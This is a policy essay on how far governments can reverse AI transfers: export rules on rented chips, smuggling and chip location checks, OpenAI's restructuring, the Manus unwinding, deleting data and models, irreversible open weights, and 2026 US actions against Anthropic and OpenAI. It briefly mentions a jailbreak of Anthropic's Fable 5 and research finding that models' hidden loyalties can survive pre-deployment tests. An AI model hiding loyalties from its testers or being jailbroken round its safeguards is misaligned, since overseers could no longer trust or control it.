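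The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will give a company based in China, or in about 20 other listed countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For each chip, this measure is:

performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

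An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which counts as about 15,800 units, so 12 million units is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. That many H200s would fill 94 eight-chip servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model, so a Chinese company can still rent enough to serve many customers. Training a frontier model would take far more, since Anthropic alone was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025.

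The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. It also covers chips that were abroad before the rule existed. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its old chips to a Chinese developer above the limit, its owner must get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Unlike most export controls, the rule lets the government restrict the use of a chip years after the sale.

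Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the period began on 19 November, when the rule was due to take effect, it ends around 17 February 2027. Until then a customer can keep training models, and afterwards it can move the trained weights to its home country. An operator that ignores the deadline risks losing access to new American chips, though its existing ones will still work.

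The rule might not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. The department had also asked Congress for authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. It now says the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. If a court disagreed, the rentals could resume as quickly as they had stopped.

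### Nearly 880,000 chips

It is easier for a government to stop a chip sale than to reverse one. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and the US Commerce Department approved about 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May, so the government could still have withdrawn every licence before any chips changed hands.

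A Commerce official told Congress in July that chip deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia then recorded $2.4 billion of sales to China from its licensed Hopper series, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping these chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that the halt includes chips Washington had already approved. Nvidia gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

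China's government also held up the trade. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports, according to unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs about $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 of them, while the stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China, and someone other than the Chinese buyers may still own it. A seller that still owns the chips can redirect them to another customer, but a buyer that has paid for them will want them delivered.

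Washington, Nvidia and Beijing could each stop a chip on its way to China, and Nvidia and Beijing did. Once a chip is running in a Chinese data centre, neither Washington nor Nvidia has much power over it. The American rule of January 2026 mostly sets conditions to meet before the sale. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them, including independent tests in the United States and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold to American customers. Nvidia could refuse to repair chips or update their software, but that would only inconvenience the chips' owners and would not bring the chips back.

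#### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Recovering smuggled chips is harder still, because somebody first has to find them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia sells to manufacturers, who build the computers and sell them to data centres and cloud companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as blaming "our customers' customers' customer".

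Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, had smuggled chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to it after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Nobody has publicly established whether Megaspeed diverted chips. If it did, the Entity List makes it harder for the company to buy more but doesn't bring back the ones it diverted.

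A chip can help to prove where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

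If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer. An answer in under 17 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a slower one may only mean that the network was busy. A smuggler can also unplug the chip, in which case an inspector has to check in person.

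On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its tool for checking chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions in use. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites. It hasn't said what happens to a customer who refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would legally require location checks.

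These checks are probably most useful because they can reveal a diversion early, while most of a customer's order is still unshipped. They can't recover chips that have already been diverted. A remote off-switch could make a stolen chip useless, but Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no such switch and shouldn't. An attacker who learned to use one could shut down hospitals and power companies.

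### Restructurings and mergers

An owner of listed shares can usually sell them within days. OpenAI isn't listed, so a government with 5% of it would have to find a private buyer. The 50% stakes in Senator Sanders's bill would be too large to sell quickly without pushing down the price. Selling either kind of stake wouldn't reverse decisions the government had already helped make with its votes.

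Undoing a change in a company's structure is much harder, especially once new investors have arrived. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Elon Musk, who had given $38 million in the early years, was already suing, accusing OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves from a charity. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he wanted the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Sam Altman and make OpenAI pay its non-profit more than $130 billion.

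On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The deadlines were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their duty to the charity. Musk said he would appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge suggested this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

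Deadlines like these can make even an unlawful transfer permanent. There are good reasons for them, since witnesses forget and other people come to rely on the transfer. OpenAI has raised more than $130 billion since the restructuring, and a court that undid it now would have to decide what the new investors were owed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted certain conditions, and they could still sue if OpenAI broke them.

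#### China's review of Manus

China did reverse a completed merger. In December 2025 Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore. Chinese regulators began a review in January 2026, and in March they barred two of its founders from leaving the country. In April they ordered the companies to cancel the deal, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was "hard to unwind a done deal" and that the order was mostly a warning.

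Following the order, Manus said on 11 August that it was becoming independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a major cross-border deal. Manus said it would also delete what certain users had produced since Meta took over on 29 December. ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that these users had until 23 August to back up their work. Manus mentioned legal requirements "in specific parts of the world" but didn't name them.

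Beijing could put pressure on Meta, an American buyer, and Manus, a Singaporean company, because two of Manus's founders were in China. Even so, the process took more than seven months from the purchase. By April, Meta had built some of Manus's technology into its own products, and its engineers had worked with Manus's staff. A regulator can make Meta return the shares and the name, but outsiders can't easily check whether Meta still uses what it learned.

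### Deleting data and models

A court or regulator can order a company to delete data, and sometimes the models trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2023 the agency ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to destroy images from its face-recognition system and any models derived from them. Anthropic's settlement with authors did not require the company to delete its models.

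Deleting a small face-recognition model costs its owner little, but a frontier developer that had to delete its best model would need to train a replacement without the forbidden data, possibly for hundreds of millions of dollars. Judges may hesitate to order that when only a small part of the training data is at issue. Some researchers are therefore trying to make models "unlearn" particular material without retraining from scratch. The results so far are unreliable, and a little further training can often bring back material the model seemed to have lost.

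An order also binds only those the authorities can reach. France's privacy regulator told Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, to delete its data on people in France, and fined it €20 million in 2022. The regulator added €5.2 million the following year because it had received no proof that Clearview had complied. Companies that cooperate can certify that they erased the copies they know about, but nobody can inspect every backup and private laptop.

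To get a court's help, a company must first prove that the other side took something. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). So even a company that is sure its secrets have leaked may get no order against the competitor it suspects.

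#### Why nobody can recall published weights

The same difficulty is far worse when anyone can download the file. Suppose 1,000 people have copies and a government orders them all to delete the weights. If each is 99% likely to obey, and they decide independently, then the chance that no copy survives is:

0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00004

That is about one in 23,000, and popular models have far more than 1,000 downloads. The owner of a single surviving copy can post it again. The file works without contacting its developer, so the developer can't disable it remotely.

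In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating, so the leak could not in practice be undone.

Removing a model from the main platforms makes it harder for newcomers to find, and ordinary companies may stop using it for fear of legal trouble. But a determined attacker can get a copy from somebody else. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open models if governments apply them at the right points in the chain. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule covered one such point in January 2025 by putting some advanced weights under export control (summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule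 and formally abolished it in November 2026.

### What the power to withdraw is worth

A developer that isn't sure whether a model is safe can publish it, wait, or offer it as a hosted service. The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Releasing the model brings society a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, everyone learns whether the model is safe. With probability 0.7 it is, and it brings a further benefit of 20. With probability 0.3 it isn't, and it causes a loss of 60 unless somebody withdraws it. The expected values are:

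irrevocable release = 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = 6

waiting for the answer = 0.7 × 20 = 14

release that can be withdrawn = 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24

Waiting avoids the loss but gives up the 10, while the developer that can withdraw its model gets the 10 and also avoids the loss. Its power to withdraw is worth 18, the difference between 24 and 6. Economists call this an option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about whether to build on unspoiled land.

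The example makes four generous assumptions. The developer learns the answer before any of the loss occurs and without releasing the model. Withdrawal is free and prevents the whole loss. Nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime.

Withdrawing the model will seldom prevent all of the loss, since users may have saved harmful answers or trained their own models on them. If withdrawal prevents only a fraction *r* of the loss, the release is worth 6 + 18*r*, which is better than waiting only if *r* is above about 44%. A developer that expects to notice misuse late might therefore be better off waiting, even with a hosted model.

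If only widespread use can reveal the danger, the developer learns nothing by waiting, and the figure of 14 is too high. It may then be sensible to give a few customers hosted access and watch what happens. That would bring in less than 10 in the first year, but it could answer the safety question with much less risk.

#### If a rival releases anyway

Advocates of open weights can reply that waiting achieves little when a competitor is about to publish. The example supports part of that reply. Suppose the rival's model is equally good and equally dangerous, and a second release would add no further benefit or harm. If the rival is certain to publish, society gets 6 whatever the developer does. If the chance is 50%, waiting is worth:

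0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10

So the rival makes waiting less valuable, but on these numbers waiting never becomes worse for society than an irrevocable release.

The developer may reach a different conclusion. Suppose that the figures describe its own gains and losses, that it would suffer the loss of 60 whoever caused it, and that it earns nothing from the rival's model. If the rival is certain to publish, waiting is worth 14 − 18, or −4, while publishing is still worth 6. The developer would do better to publish if the chance of a rival release were above 44%. Two developers who each expected the other to publish could both publish, even though society would have been better off if both had waited.

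### When a transfer stops mattering

A transfer that nobody can reverse may still lose its importance. In a second illustrative example, a company receives chips that make up 5% of the world's computing power, and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. If the company buys nothing more, its share after *t* years is:

5% ÷ 2.5<sup>*t*</sup>

The chips' share of total compute falls to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. They still do as much work as before, but everyone else has much more compute.

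The real numbers are close to this. If each of the 879,000 approved chips is about as powerful as an H100, together they equal 4.4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Growth in that stock hasn't obviously slowed. Nvidia (2026) reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October, and newer chips do more work per dollar. On this view, a mistaken chip sale is a problem for a few years, while a published model that can help make a biological weapon will be just as capable in ten years.

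The compute that Chinese companies already own may be a better comparison than world share. All the approved chips together would have nearly doubled what those companies owned at the end of 2025. CNA reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for about $900,000, around three times the price of a year earlier. The H200 is two generations old, but an older chip can become more valuable where buyers can't get anything better.

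The calculation also fails if early use of the chips helps their owner get further ahead. Most simply, the owner can earn money with them and buy more. A company that triples its stock of chips each year would go from 5% to 7.2% of the world's total in two years, because its stock would grow faster than everyone else's.

Better algorithms could have the same effect. To keep its effective share at 5% without buying chips, the company would need to improve its algorithms 2.5-fold each year and keep those improvements secret, on top of the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues expect everyone to get. That seems very hard unless AI does most of the research, and competitors might still copy the methods or discover them independently.

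A group that used a temporary lead to seize a government or steal a competitor's weights would need to succeed only once, so it wouldn't have to keep its share of the world's chips afterwards. A blockade of Taiwan could also preserve that share by stopping other companies from buying new chips.

Refusing a transfer can also have lasting effects. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market, where it can improve its chips and sell more of them. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents this as the strongest argument against the proposed restrictions. A later president could allow the sales again, but couldn't remove the factories Huawei had built in the meantime. Huang has an obvious interest in making this argument. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 also weakens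 it, because the Chinese government is already protecting that market.

### Evidence on how long a transfer matters

The February 2027 deadline for rented chips could help test how much those chips matter to Chinese developers. Researchers could list the Chinese developers that relied on data centres abroad and measure how far their models trail the best American ones, before the deadline and for two years after it. They could then do the same for Chinese developers that mostly used chips in China. If both groups keep pace, the rented chips mattered less than Washington thought. The result would be hard to interpret if many developers in the first group got licences, bought smuggled chips or switched to Huawei.

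A company could test whether the advantage of early access to a model compounds. It would give two research teams equal staff and chips, but give one team its newest model six months before the other. If the second team caught up within a few months of getting the model, the early lead was temporary. If the first team was still pulling ahead a year later because its early discoveries had led to others, even a short period of exclusive access could matter for a long time. The company would have to stop the teams from sharing results, and repeat the experiment with several pairs of teams to rule out luck.

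To judge the danger from published weights, researchers need to know whether defences have caught up with what the model can do. Its rank a year after release is a poor guide to this. In cybersecurity, they could test an old open model every six months and count how many current systems it can still break into. A falling count would mean that some of the harm was being undone. In biology, they could ask whether vaccines, detection and screening of DNA orders would now stop an attack that the model could have helped with at its release.

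Deletion is easier to test if the owner of a dataset plants unusual sentences in it, found nowhere else, before handing it over. If a developer certifies that it has erased the data, but a model it trains the next year can complete those sentences, the developer probably kept a copy. If the model can't complete them, that is much weaker evidence that the data was erased, because models can't reproduce most of the text that appears only once in their training data.

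## What governments can already command without a new AI law

In 2026 the American government took control of some AI models without waiting for an AI law. It shut Anthropic out of military work, forced the company to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, and got OpenAI to delay a launch. It used older laws on procurement and exports, and sometimes it just asked. This kind of power can stop a company from releasing something dangerous, but it can also remove a restriction that the company was right to impose.

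### The order against Anthropic

The first dispute began with a contract for Anthropic's Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two barring mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

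The department directed the model's use, and Anthropic had only a contractual promise that the department would observe those limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems.

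On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to give in. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

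The written justification came later, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. It argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and criticised the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with different wording. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

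#### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond section 3252, which gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the day after the designation, the department's negotiator had written to Anthropic, "I think we are very close here." She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

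On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that, in the majority's view, Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's criticism was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

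The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. Anthropic can't change a model the department is already running, but it trains the next one and could make it refuse more requests. The majority thought this was enough to worry about. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. Lamerton and Roger found that hidden loyalties can survive such tests, but a refusal to do ordinary military work should be much easier to notice.

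The wider ban can no longer be enforced, but the FASCSA designation still keeps Claude out of the department's systems and contractors' work for it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

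Whether the government removed a useful check depends partly on who should decide how an army uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vital supplier creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to change suppliers, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do so. But the uncertainty doesn't explain why contractors also had to end their unrelated business with Anthropic.

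### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter suspended access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

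The legal basis was export control. American rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule.

The letter did not give specific reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws Fable found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to the problems. Outsiders would need the test results to judge the two accounts.

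The government eased the controls on 26 June by letting a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to work with the government on how to release future models, and that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The government used a problem with one model to gain influence over Anthropic's future models.

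Anthropic objected publicly but complied, and the controls ended before a court ruled on them. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review that Anthropic relied on in California. Anthropic would have been left mainly with claims that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. It could have argued that it was not exporting the models, since customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. The November rule on rented chips raises a similar question about services.

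The letter added a check on a commercial release, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The episode may also change how developers treat customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

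### A voluntary review and a delayed launch

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review system for frontier models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains that a review may take up to 30 days and focuses on advanced hacking abilities and other national security concerns. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

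Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. But the disclaimer covers only the order's own provisions, so it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls, as the department did ten days later.

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

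Officials published no finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous and issued no formal order that OpenAI could challenge. Nobody outside the talks can know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, but it had just watched Anthropic lose two models, and the delay probably harmed it less than a similar letter would have.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules for this review in early August but did not publish them. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models they cover, who can read the rules, and whether they prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators have written to the administration asking for answers. Companies may not have seen the rules, which would make them hard to challenge.

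*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that none of the government's steps creates a licensing system by itself. The centre is left-leaning, but the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar worry. It argues that an administration that stands between a developer and its revenue can extract concessions from it.

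A licensing system needs a requirement to get permission, a standard for granting it and a penalty for going ahead without it. The events of June are fairly good evidence that developers want permission and fear a penalty. But one withdrawn release and one delayed launch don't show that every new model needs approval. The standard is also secret. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the June process "almost vibes-based".

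### Shares without power, and power without shares

None of this required the government to own part of a developer. Its stake in the chipmaker Intel brought it little formal control. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with grants Intel had been awarded but not yet received. Intel said the government would get no board seat or special right to information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

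About two weeks earlier, before the government owned any of those shares, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met the president and kept his job.

Lau and colleagues describe Trump intervening in the opposite direction at Nvidia in November 2026. In their account, Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. They write that it had reversed course by 23 November, after Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance pressed directors to reinstate him.

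The government has no reported stake in Nvidia that would have given Trump a vote. But his administration decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China, so the directors had good reason to listen to him. They may also have changed their minds because Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner".

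The Intel stake and the Nvidia intervention suggest that a government's influence depends much more on what it can grant or refuse than on how many shares it holds. An AI developer that refused to give the government a stake would therefore still be open to pressure.

### China and the Gulf states

China's government can use similar powers more widely. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the country's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator could prevent the sale even though the buyers could afford the chips and Washington allowed it.

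The same regulator enforced data rules against Didi, a ride-hailing company. In July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, the regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later, after Didi had left the New York exchange, the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violating laws on network security, data security and personal information. Beijing's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus shows that it can also intervene in the sale of a business that has moved abroad.

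American officials also gave instructions by letter or in private in 2026, but a developer in the United States can contest them. Anthropic criticised the president's order, sued and obtained an injunction that blocked the wider ban within about a month. A Chinese company would have little chance of doing the same. The difference between the two countries was smaller in June, when Anthropic had to obey first and the export statute left it few grounds to sue.

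Gulf governments mostly hold AI assets as investors. In 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The shares reportedly had no voting rights. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, so it had some control over who could own even non-voting shares.

Gulf states that build their own data centres still need the US government's permission to buy advanced chips for them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

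### The Defense Production Act

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Its main power lets the president require companies to accept orders necessary for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risks up to a year in prison. Companies aren't liable for breaking contracts with other customers if complying with the act forces them to.

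This power suits compute well because cloud companies already sell computing time, so the government could order some and be served before other customers. If it ordered the capacity of Colossus 1, for example, Anthropic might lose chips it had rented and be unable to claim damages from SpaceX.

It's much less clear that the Act covers model weights. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude and that its two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same file with two clauses removed from the contract. An order to retrain the model to refuse less would be harder to defend, because the company would have to make a new product. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on it.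 Judge Lin observed, however, that the threat made little sense beside the designation, since the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

The Defense Production Act probably doesn't let a president take model weights. It once included a power to requisition property, but that expired in 1953. When Harry Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution.

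Other parts of the Act could support limits on developers. In 2023, Joe Biden used its information-gathering power to order developers to report their largest training runs. The Act also lets competitors make government-approved agreements with some protection from competition law. Amodei's plan to pace AI development would need such an agreement. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so Congress can decide at each renewal whether they should cover AI models.

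| Power | What officials can do with it | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Stop buying a company's models | A court, if they are punishing speech |
| FASCSA designation | Keep a product out of military systems and contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit, though its panel refused |
| Export-control letter | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Congress, or a court on narrow grounds |
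| Request to a developer | Ask it to delay a launch | The developer, if it is willing to risk a conflict |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders ahead of other customers' | A court, or Congress by letting the power lapse |
| Pressure on a board | Ask directors to keep or remove an executive | The directors |

### Whether weights are speech

A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects its right to publish model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code, the text programmers write, can be protected speech because they use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code could be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

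Weights fit these precedents awkwardly. Nobody writes them one by one, and people can't read them as they would read code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a developer's choices about what a model should say or refuse affect the weights.

If a restriction on publishing model weights targets the ideas in the file, the government normally has to show a court that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means. If the restriction targets what the file can do, the government needs an important interest and must avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on weights that can help make a biological weapon might pass either test, but a ban on all capable open models would probably fail the first.

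No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The Anthropic rulings concerned the company's public criticism, which is clearly speech. The D.C. Circuit treated trained refusals as a feature of a product, and the government might cite that in a future case. An order to retrain a model would also raise the question of whether the government was forcing the developer to express views it rejects.

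### Speed and favouritism

The best reason to let officials act alone is that a dangerous model could cause harm before Congress or a court could respond. Anthropic disabled two models the same day it received the letter, and no new statute could have worked that fast. Courts also hesitate to interfere in a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

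Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the details of a jailbreak would teach people how to use it. But officials could withhold those details and still publish the rule they applied, the date of their decision and the names of the organisations that got early access.

Without those facts, outsiders can't tell caution from favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. In one, an administration gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democrats. In the other, a president holds up one developer's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. The best evidence of actual abuse is Judge Lin's finding of retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed with her about the motive for the designation it reviewed.

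A government that chooses a model's first users also decides who gets the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson and his colleagues. It could reduce the danger by choosing independent security researchers and legislators from both parties, but would increase the danger by choosing mainly its allies.

Emergency powers could be quick and still have limits. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. A similar deadline on the June letter would have required officials to justify or drop the controls by 26 June. They withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

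### Rulings, records and statutes that would settle it

The full D.C. Circuit could decide whether a supplier "manipulates" a product by openly training limits into it. If the panel's answer stands, the Defense Department can threaten any AI company that does so with the same designation. A court would have to decide in a separate case whether access to a hosted model is an export. Such a case requires a developer willing to sue the department that licenses its products, so the question could stay open for a long time.

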